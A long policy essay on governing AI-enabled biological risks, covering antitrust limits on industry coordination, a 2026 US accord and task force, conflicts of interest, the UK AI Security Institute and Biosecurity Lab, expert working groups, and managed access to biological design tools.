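Companies that want to act together without waiting for a law face a different legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually share safety research and write technical standards together, but they risk breaking the law if they agree on what to sell, when to sell it or whom to refuse. The Justice Department or an injured party could sue if several AI developers jointly delayed their biology models for six months, or if DNA manufacturers agreed to turn away the same customer.

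A safety motive may not protect members of a mixed body from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1988 the Court ruled against makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, who had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic rival. It held that the makers could not escape an antitrust suit by calling this an attempt to influence the governments that adopted the association's code.

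Encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that approval from government employees gave no immunity unless a statute provided it. Many biosecurity agreements would probably survive a challenge, since courts generally weigh an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition. But a company's lawyers want to know whether an agreement is legal before the company signs it, and losing can mean paying three times the damages. Jointly asking for a law is much safer, because antitrust law generally protects lobbying. AI executives did this in June when they urged Congress to require DNA screening.

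One way for competitors to agree with protection is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for mobilising industry. It works roughly like this:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds a threat to national defence or to preparations for it. The Act's definition of national defence also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.
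2. Officials and companies draft a voluntary agreement, under federal supervision and with a record of their meetings.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, certifies that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do the job.
4. Companies that join get a defence against antitrust claims for what they do within the agreement.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this route during the COVID-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate production and deliveries. A similar agreement could, in principle, let AI developers and DNA manufacturers coordinate their response to a dangerous new capability, but joining would be voluntary. It would also be of little use if officials began drafting it during an emergency. The pandemic agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared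 a national emergency.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia that sets out agreed practices. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, where "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. According to the terms quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises to monitor its models for dangers including biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The signatories also said that it might make sense to eventually make these steps law.

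Each company picks its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could keep the same promise with tests of very different difficulty. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which might narrow the gap. But they are competitors, and a president's signature does not exempt their meetings from antitrust law. Agreeing on how to test a model for biological risk would probably be legally safe, but agreeing to hold a model back would need something like a section 708 agreement.

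Trump announced the accompanying task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the idea followed his meeting with the AI executives. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. The members also include the vice-president and the defence secretary. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

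The task force's remit includes biology. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it named biosecurity as one of the risks it would address and decided to commission a report on these risks from the president's science advisers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But none of its three committees focuses on biology. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes one on reporting and response, one on critical infrastructure, and one on law enforcement and responsibility. A separate working group will oversee how companies carry out the accord.

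The force appears to be advisory, with very senior members. It has 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from the first meeting, and must give the president a report. Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would come through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. The Hindustan Times says the charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. The White House account of the first meeting mentions protocols for such warnings but says the group did not discuss new laws or rules.

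*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), a trade press article, criticises the Super Intelligence Force partly for lacking the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that works with companies to protect networks and essential services. A biologist could make a similar complaint, since none of the officials named to lead the force or its groups runs a health or science agency. The force plans to consult AI companies, but no developer has a reported seat. It has the rank that Dybul wanted for his task forces, but much less of the mixed membership.

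Two Democrats in Congress raised more basic objections. Lori Trahan said the force had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The history of recombinant DNA suggests that voluntary rules can work without a law from Congress, though companies in the 1970s had reason to fear that Congress would pass one. They have less reason to fear that now, because Trump has rejected calls for more regulation.

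### Fixed triggers or discretion

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), Raj Panjabi, a physician who held that post under President Biden, argues that the accord leaves out the most important decision, which is when a risk has become serious enough to act on. He objects that companies will largely decide this for themselves. He wants officials to agree in advance on observable warning signs, or triggers, and to pair each with an action.

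Panjabi's example comes from 2023, when H5N1 infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi said no, because his team had already chosen sustained transmission between people as the trigger for raising the alarm. The team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found nothing unusual. The trigger prevented a false alarm and would have made a real one harder to dismiss.

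For AI, Panjabi proposes three. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. The second is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He deliberately leaves out a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question, because the person who receives it still has to make something with it.

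The actions are less convincing than the triggers. He pairs the novice with independent testing of models before release, and the suspicious order with watermarks and tracing tools for design systems. Both are ways of finding out whether the trigger has occurred. They do not settle who should do what once it has, such as whether a company must withdraw the model or the health department must warn DNA manufacturers. Wider screening, which he pairs with the loss of the experience barrier, is closer to a response, though it would be more useful before that barrier fell.

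The flu comparison also makes fixed triggers look slightly more workable than they would be for AI. Epidemiologists know what sustained transmission looks like, and Panjabi's team had earlier years to compare with. Nobody has such a baseline for how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory. Nobody can test the whole path to a weapon either, as Guerra pointed out, so officials who wait for proof that experience no longer matters may get it from an attack.

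Clayton prefers to leave more room for judgement. He expects rules for AI to grow out of dialogue, citing how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Officials with discretion can respond to dangers that nobody put on a list, which is a serious advantage in biology. The government's new research policy moved from mainly listed pathogens to a broader test of risk, but the change made the policy vague, as its critics complain. The Super Intelligence Force also lacks the inspectors and legal powers that back up financial regulators' conversations.

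A body that relies on discretion is also easily swayed by pressure. The biosecurity board had no agreed test for when a flu paper was too dangerous to publish, so its members had to argue about the standard and the papers at the same time, while the journals waited. Companies that set their own thresholds have a related problem, as Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 shows.

A mixed body could agree in advance which test results require a decision, without agreeing what the decision must be. If a tester found that novices using a new model were completing a dangerous laboratory step at an agreed rate, the company would have to tell the task force within a day. The task force would then have to meet within a week and publish its decision, or at least the fact that it had made one. Its members would still be free to decide that the result was a fluke. The 1976 guidelines were similar in that they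 tied each class of experiment to a level of containment, and NIH changed the levels as it learned more.

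## Members, staff and money

A task force that is free to dismiss a worrying test result as a fluke needs members who can judge whether the result is real. The people best able to judge often work for the company that sells the model. An engineer who ran the test knows which tasks her team dropped, how often the model seemed to be guessing, and how easily a determined user could get past the filters. But her salary depends on the company, and she may own shares that will be worth more if the model is released on time. A university virologist has no such stake but may not see the model until the day of the meeting.

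The engineer has a conflict of interest, meaning a private interest that could sway her judgement. It could sway her even if she is honest, since people who have spent two years building safeguards tend to believe in them. It could also make her stricter, because an employee of a large company might sincerely favour expensive tests that a small competitor can't afford.

American law explicitly allows this trade-off. Outside experts on federal advisory committees normally may not take part in matters that affect their own finances, but an agency can waive the ban if it certifies that its need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

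### What the usual remedies miss

The mildest remedy is for members to disclose their employers, shares and grants so that everyone else can allow for them. People are bad at making that allowance. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, the average value they suggested rose from about $20 to about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than volunteers who knew nothing about the incentive.

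Declarations can also miss indirect ties. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that a United Nations panel is close to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel has assessed. A form that covered only jobs and shares would not reveal such a tie.

A recusal rule requires a member to leave the room while the others decide something that affects her employer. This works for a narrow question, such as whether one company's model passed a test, but works badly when the group is deciding how hard the test should be, because that decision affects every developer. If everyone with an interest stepped out, the group might have nobody left who had run such a test.

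Ties are common even outside the companies, because AI testing is a small field. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals among the organisations that worked with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation, ARC, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. Even if he had recused himself from discussions of ARC's own work, he could hardly have avoided every discussion about testing.

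Cooling-off periods make officials wait, often for a year or two, before they can lobby former colleagues or join a company they dealt with. These rules are meant to manage moves like Matt Clifford's. He was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and he later advised the prime minister on AI. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was leading international affairs at Anthropic, and that he praised the government for opening its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which Anthropic supports. Nothing in the article suggests that he broke a rule.

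These cooling-off rules apply only to people leaving government, though officials also rely on research by people who have never worked there. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang was at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data, when he and his colleagues published the study of how much LLMs help novices with computer-based biology tasks. He has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. His move is no reason to doubt the study, but a cooling-off rule for officials would not cover it. A government could impose a waiting period on people arriving from industry, but a two-year wait would mean hiring experts who had last worked on a model two years earlier.

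A chair from outside the industry can set the agenda and insist on a vote that members would rather avoid. But she depends on members and staff for the facts, and might not notice if a company's summary left out the test runs that went badly. A chair with the expertise to notice has probably worked or invested in AI.

Separate funding, which Dybul wanted for his task forces, stops a company from punishing a critical report by withdrawing its money. Drug makers must pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, so no single company can cut off the agency's money over a decision it dislikes. But companies still have influence, because the agency negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, including targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. A body that tests AI models may also depend on companies for access to models before release, even if those companies pay it nothing.

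These measures don't change how people have learned to think. Someone who trained at an AI company may still see biological risk mainly in terms of models' test scores after selling her shares.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Britain tried to solve the problem by hiring the experts as government staff. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its original purpose was to help the country adopt safe AI. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament.

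Ministers named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair in June, a month before Dybul published his proposal. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the new taskforce the agility and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government’s AI taskforce*. This gave him roughly the rank that heads of task forces would have had under the model Dybul proposed.

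Hogarth knew the industry well. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018 and co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm. Tech Monitor reported that he would sell his AI interests. A later UK government declaration shows that he remained a partner at Plural and a director of several technology companies, and that he had agreed measures with the department's most senior civil servant to manage potential conflicts. Selling shares in AI developers removes the most obvious conflict, but an investor can still benefit when companies spend more on AI in general. One of the companies in the declaration, Oriole Networks, develops optical links for AI data centres.

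The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government". It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would be marking their own homework. Sunak repeated this argument three years later, saying in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the marking was "the job of democratic institutions".

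The Frontier AI Taskforce started in June 2023 with one AI researcher and needed more to assess the companies' AI. In its second progress report, it called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge. They could earn far more at the leading companies, which also offered prestige and the chance to learn, and pay in the industry had risen sharply.

Recruitment nonetheless went well. AISI's *Third progress report* recorded 23 new researchers since October, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By the following spring, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI, and one of its research directors, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The government gained people who knew how companies build and test models, though some of them had former colleagues at the companies they now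 dealt with and might later want to return.

The Taskforce changed its name again in November 2023, becoming the AI Safety Institute when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It began testing models before their release within about eight months of starting work. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit, which still covered biology. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and leave bias and free speech to others.

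The institute had less biological expertise of its own at first. The seven initial members of its advisory board included security officials, computer scientists and a family doctor, but no virologist. The institute brought in outside help, including RAND and Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy.

In May 2024 the institute published results for five language models on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. The models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute didn't name the models, so readers could learn about the field in general but couldn't tell which product deserved more caution. It may have had little choice, because it relied on developers for voluntary access.

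The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could give better troubleshooting advice than PhD-level experts, and that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. Because a protocol is a written plan, these figures are better evidence about planning than about practical work.

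### Pay and budgets in London and Washington

The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute shortly after the Bletchley summit and renamed it in June 2025.

Pay explains little of the difference between the two. The British institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year (about $194,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate), more than half of it a special allowance on top of a civil-service salary. Pay rules capped salaries for most American federal staff at about $195,000 in 2025. Anthropic has advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, before any shares, so neither government can compete on pay alone.

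The British institute could afford many more people than the American one. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the American institute in the 2024 budget year. Britain's initial £100 million was worth more than ten times as much, although it was not an annual budget. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Reid calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

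The extra £120 million is about 1.3% of the operating expenses of Anthropic alone last year, which were more than $12 billion according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The institute has to test several companies' models.

Taxpayers fund the institute, but companies help fund some of its research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI models behave as intended. This is much less troubling than letting OpenAI pay for the test of its own model. But managers who want this support renewed have a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models their colleagues are testing.

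### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's next institution will depend on the companies much more directly. The government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026, as part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative. The Cabinet Office lists these contributions:

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Public funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
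| Anthropic | Model credits, access to models and technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models | None given |
| Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models of biology | Access to its models, and technical expertise | None given |

Up to two thirds of the headline total is therefore in-kind support from companies. Even if Anthropic provided none of its share, OpenAI's contribution would match the government's. These figures probably overstate what the companies are giving up, because each company sets the price of its own credits, and running a model for an additional customer usually costs less than that price.

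Help in kind also leaves the lab less freedom than cash. The lab can spend OpenAI credits only with OpenAI, not on a virologist's salary or a freezer. The £100 million of public money has to cover almost everything that happens away from a computer. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government did not say over what period it would spend the money.

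If the lab builds a system that reads hospital and wastewater data for signs of an unusual outbreak, and tunes it around one company's model for three years, it will have to pay full price or rebuild much of the system when the credits run out. A change in the company's safeguards could disrupt the work sooner by blocking questions the scientists need to ask. The company may also be able to see those questions, which could show it what weaknesses in Britain's defences worry the lab most. Scientists who know all this might hesitate to publish a paper that embarrasses a supplier.

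OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and the government seems aware of the general danger of relying on foreign technology. In the Treasury's announcement of the same package, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain could not afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas.

The companies reasonably reply that defenders need the best models because attackers may get them too. A lab that designed vaccines with weaker tools would work more slowly when speed mattered most. No British ministry can build such a model, and free credits leave more public money for laboratory work. Other groups are making similar arrangements. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reported that DeepMind had already formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups.

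This is a strong case for using the models but a weaker one for accepting them for free. The government could have bought access under an ordinary contract, which would have cost taxpayers more but preserved its right to change suppliers. Having several suppliers helps because the lab can compare their models and move some work between them. The arrangement would be safer still if the agreements let the lab publish unfavourable results without permission, kept its questions private and guaranteed notice before access ended. The government's announcement contains none of these terms.

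For now, the lab's job limits the conflict. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. In November, Hindustan Times described the lab's second objective as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The Cabinet Office includes preventing threats in the lab's broad mission but doesn't mention testing the backers' models or judging their safeguards, which remains the AI Security Institute's work.

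The lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the regulation of drugs that AI helps to design. DeepMind, one of the lab's partners, has a commercial interest in that advice because its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs with AI.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. In its announcement, the government gave no other details of the committee and did not name a director, site or start date. Ministers could exclude the backers' employees from the committee, or at least from its discussions of suppliers. They hope to attract philanthropic money, which would make the lab less dependent on the AI companies if the donors had no stake in those companies.

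### Who is missing

Bodies that AI specialists set up tend to lack working virologists. The lab should do better than the Taskforce's first board, because its partners include Britain's public health, animal health and defence laboratories. Virologists have interests too. Many depend on grants for the experiments that a task force might restrict, and the flu specialists who met at the World Health Organization in 2012 favoured publishing the H5N1 papers in full.

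McCluskey (2026), in *Universities are underused national security assets in the AI era*, argues that the government underuses universities more generally, and that their expertise is spread across institutions and only intermittently connected to national priorities. He is promoting his own field, since his example is a £13.5 million university consortium that develops detectors for airborne pathogens. But the example is useful for the new lab, because an AI model can find a pattern in detector readings only if someone has built the detector, and model credits don't pay for that.

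The developers of biological design tools are harder to represent. Many are university groups or small non-profits with no policy staff, yet they make decisions that matter for safety. The team behind Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. If only the largest AI companies help write the rules, they will naturally think of measures that suit a chatbot, such as monitoring accounts and filtering answers. A university group that releases a model for download has no accounts to monitor. Basecamp Research's place in the British lab is welcome, but one company cannot represent all these developers.

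Nobody has the authority to choose a delegate for open-source communities, and the person who adapts an open-weight model may be a student working alone. A task force could invite the people who maintain widely used tools, or the platforms that host those tools, and pay them for their time. They could at least explain which safeguards users would quickly remove.

Poorer countries often have no seat on these task forces, though they would suffer badly in a pandemic and might wait longest for a vaccine. Leaving them out can also hurt richer countries, because detecting outbreaks early requires samples and data from wherever they begin. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 flu to the World Health Organization's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a system for sharing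 flu viruses and the benefits that come from them.

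## How technical working groups reach a recommendation

To turn its members' knowledge into advice that someone can follow, a task force usually gives the detailed work to a technical working group, a smaller set of experts who study a specific question and report back. Dybul gave his proposed working groups a long list of subjects in 2023. A subject such as model testing is too broad for a group to resolve, but the group can answer a narrower question, such as which biological AI tools should be restricted to vetted users.

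A working group normally starts with a charter and a decision about scope. The organisers then choose experts, who gather evidence, debate it and write a draft. Outsiders review the draft, and the parent body decides whether to adopt it. Groups working on AI and biology have been good at assembling experts and publishing papers. They have had more trouble with the first and last steps, because often nobody with power asked for their advice or has to respond to it.

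### Charter and scope

A useful charter states the question, the deadline, and which official or company must respond to the recommendation. If it names no recipient, the group can finish on time and still have no effect.

Members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium advised NIST, which decided what to publish. This gave the consortium a clearer recipient for its advice than most such groups had. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 member organisations, which signed research agreements with the agency. The consortium's five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), and safety and security. None dealt only with biology.

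A government can change a working group's charter after members have joined. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement that dropped AI safety from the skills it wanted from them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". For a few months, biologists on the consortium might reasonably have wondered whether the government still wanted their results. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June, it kept biosecurity in the institute's remit.

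A technical working group's scope determines what it leaves out. A recent example comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that help users design or engineer biology or plan experiments, especially when an AI agent operates them. It mostly leaves out tools for harmless classification, interpretation and quality control.

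Excluding analytic tools from review saves a working group from spending weeks on software that sorts bacteria by species. The line between analytic tools and design tools is hard to draw, though, because a program that only predicts a virus's properties can help someone choose between designs. A group that excludes every tool labeled analytic could miss such a program.

### Choosing the experts

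NTI convened two working groups in autumn 2024 to support its AIxBio Global Forum. One met online on 25 September to discuss safeguards for biological design tools, and the other met on 17 October to discuss how to spot new developments, assess risks and test models. More than 50 experts from large AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations attended the two sessions, according to Teran's article for NTI. One participant valued having people from neighbouring fields such as DNA screening and laboratory automation, because progress in those fields could make AI more dangerous.

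The field is small, so the same people contribute to many of its documents. Sarah Carter was the lead author of the 2023 report that proposed an international forum, signed the public statement associated with NTI's forum, and co-wrote NTI's framework for managed access. Tom Inglesby and Steph Guerra also signed the statement. Inglesby is an author of a prominent list of dangerous AI capabilities, and Guerra is an author of the proceedings of a workshop that RAND held with Helena. This overlap isn't improper, but a minister who finds that several of these documents agree shouldn't count them as independent opinions.

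### Evidence

Evidence on biological design tools is scarce. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures when they wrote *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025). Most existing tests were designed for LLMs, which can take a written exam, but a model that produces DNA sequences needs a different sort of test. To test Evo 2, its developers adapted an existing performance benchmark.

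The most direct test of an AI model's ability to design biology would be to make what it designs and see whether it works. If the design is for a dangerous virus, the test could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked researchers for "peaceful proxies", harmless tasks that measure the same ability. A working group that relies on a proxy has to judge how much the result proves. For example, success in designing a virus that infects bacteria may be weak evidence that a model can design one that infects people.

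### Disagreement

With so little direct evidence, groups depend heavily on expert opinion, and they can lose much of its variety before drafting begins. If the most senior person speaks first, others may adjust their views or keep quiet. Asking for written answers in advance helps. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues used questionnaires to record people's views before the 2025 workshop in Paris, which about 25 experts attended.

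The published text can also omit disagreement. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* has 43 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They warn that, without adequate safeguards, AI could within a few years help a malicious actor design pathogens worse than those in nature. They ask governments, companies and others to work together on governance and technical protections. The statement contains no threshold, deadline or specific rule, which must have made it easier to sign. The signatories also speak only for themselves, so the signature of an Anthropic employee does not commit the company to anything.

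Of the 19 members named on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, 13 signed the statement. Outsiders can't tell whether the other six, including the member from Google DeepMind, disagreed with it, joined the forum later, or have employers who discourage signing such statements.

From the US biosecurity board's split vote on Fouchier's flu paper, officials learned that the case for publication was contested, and they could ask the minority why. The National Academies let committee members publish a dissent in the report itself. Few of the recent groups on AI and biology offer anything similar, though a dissent would add only a few pages to their reports.

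### Drafting and review

One or two people normally write the draft. Carter and Butchello (2026) began work on *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* by holding six interviews with developers and funders who had restricted access to a tool or database, or had considered it. They then interviewed 15 people, who also commented on an early version, and circulated a full draft before an online workshop in September 2025. They make clear that they alone wrote the paper.

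This probably produced a clearer paper than a committee would have written. But readers have to rely on phrases such as "many interviewees" and "a few project participants" to guess how much support each idea had. The process was also slow. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) had recommended a written framework for managed access 14 months before this one appeared.

Drafts often go wrong when the authors soften the wording until everyone can accept it. NTI's October group called for robust, standardised ways of evaluating models, which probably no one would oppose. The September group discussed something specific enough for an engineer to start work on, a standard for metadata. This information would accompany a design and help a DNA manufacturer understand what its creator intended. By early 2026 NTI had produced such a standard, according to Yassif, a senior adviser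 there. It will be useful only if design tools record the information and manufacturers read it.

Ideally, reviewers have no stake in the draft. At the National Academies, the committee doesn't learn who its reviewers are until the report comes out, and the sponsor can't edit the text. Carter and Butchello thank six people for substantive comments. One is the lead author of the index from which they adapted their misuse scenarios, another works for the think tank that co-published that index, and a third is Yassif. These people know the subject well, but they are unlikely to ask whether the index was the right place to start.

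### Who adopts the result

NTI's working groups send their output to the full forum for discussion. The forum has more than 25 members and no authority over any government or company. NTI's list of the forum's activity since 2024 contains meetings, statements, recommendations and regular surveys of new technology, but no decision by a government or company to adopt the forum's advice.

NTI itself has pointed out that there is no official body. In February 2025, it and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for senior leaders that simulated extremists using AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. Afterwards, O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* concluded that governments needed an official international forum for these risks.

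The RAND and Helena workshops had no parent body to report to. On 14 and 15 January 2026, 22 people met in Washington, including AI researchers, industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. According to *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026), the organisers split them into small teams and asked for ways to reduce risk at different points, such as the models, supply chains and gaps in governance. The teams proposed technical, policy, operational and organisational measures, noted what each depended on and how it might fail, and drew up preliminary roadmaps showing who would be responsible.

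On 7 May, 15 specialists in biosecurity, health, AI, national security and foreign policy turned the measures into implementation plans. According to RAND, they had to identify the resources each plan needed, the people whose help it required and how to tell whether it had worked. Most workshops don't get this far. But the May participants were policy specialists, and the plans may need cooperation from the kinds of companies and laboratories that attended in January. RAND presents the plans, which don't bind anyone, as strategies that others could pursue.

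RAND has also published *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, which selects seven strategies, containing 12 measures, based on how practical and effective they seem. In August another RAND report set out nine strategies, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Officials have plenty of ideas but still have to choose between overlapping lists, and a working group with a proper charter could do that for them.

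The advice of NIST's consortium came closer to official adoption, because NIST could turn it into federal guidance. In January 2025 the agency published a second draft of its guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful AI models, with additional material on biological risks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the draft came from the consortium, and companies would be free to ignore even a final version.

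The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations can be put into practice the fastest, because its member companies run the models and could apply an idea from a brief the next day. In 2025 the Forum published briefs that classified biological safety tests and defences against misuse, and in July 2026 it added the brief on agents and tools. However, the briefs do not oblige companies to act, and most developers of biological design tools are not members.

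More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, have pledged to test AI systems for safety and security problems before release. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed, point out that the pledge doesn't define which capabilities to test for. A working group could define them.

### Which biological AI tools should have managed access?

Suppose a health ministry asks a working group which biological AI tools should be available only to vetted users, and promises to respond to the group's recommendation within 60 days. The group has to agree on what makes a tool dangerous before it looks at any.

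Pannu and colleagues advise against starting with a list of pathogens. Such lists are clear, and they work well for controlling physical samples, but they can miss new organisms and traits borrowed from several old ones. Pannu's team asks instead what a model enables its user to do. They took 13 kinds of experimental result that a 2024 US policy had singled out for review and described AI capabilities that could help bring each one about. Nine belong to dual-use research in general, such as making a toxin more potent or a pathogen harder to detect. The other four concern pandemics:

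- making a pathogen spread more easily between people;
- making it cause worse disease;
- helping it evade human immunity;
- recreating or acquiring an extinct or potentially pandemic pathogen.

Pannu and colleagues would test for these four first, because a pathogen can keep spreading after its release, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. The working group might reasonably dispute this order. A single toxic protein is easier to make than a virus, so a tool for designing toxins could be more likely to cause harm, even if the harm would be smaller. The group would also have to compare the list with the seven dangerous outcomes in the policy that replaced the 2024 one.

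Next the group needs to know what tools exist. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of them in September 2025. Chan and colleagues give its total as 1,107 tools from 76 countries, while *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of RAND Europe slides (Zakaria, 2026), gives 1,131. But both report that the researchers assessed 57 advanced tools in detail. They scored each tool for its potential for misuse and for how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

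RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* classifies 13 of the 57 tools it assesses in detail as red, meaning high concern, 15 as amber, meaning that someone should examine them case by case, and the other 29 as needing no immediate action. These counts match the 23%, 26% and 51% in Zakaria's slides. The percentages can't be applied to all 1,107 tools, because the researchers deliberately picked advanced ones for the detailed assessment.

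Eight of the 13 most worrying tools in the index, the red group, are fully open-source (61.5%). Reclassifying one tool would change that figure by almost eight percentage points. Openness may also have helped put some of these tools in the red group, since availability counts towards the score. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it is. The figure is still useful to the ministry because it shows how many of these tools are already out of their developers' control.

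A red rating is a reason to test a tool, and Zakaria describes the index as a way to choose candidates for deeper assessment. The group would need the tools' names to test them. The public index withholds them, probably to avoid giving attackers a guide, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon. The ministry would have to arrange confidential access to the names so that the group could check scores and hear the developers' side.

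To turn ratings into rules, the group could borrow Carter and Butchello's four risk levels. Carter and Butchello distinguish between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through a hosted service, where they send requests and receive results but the developer keeps the model. They accept lighter checks on users of a hosted service because the developer can watch for unusual use and make sure the safeguards stay on.

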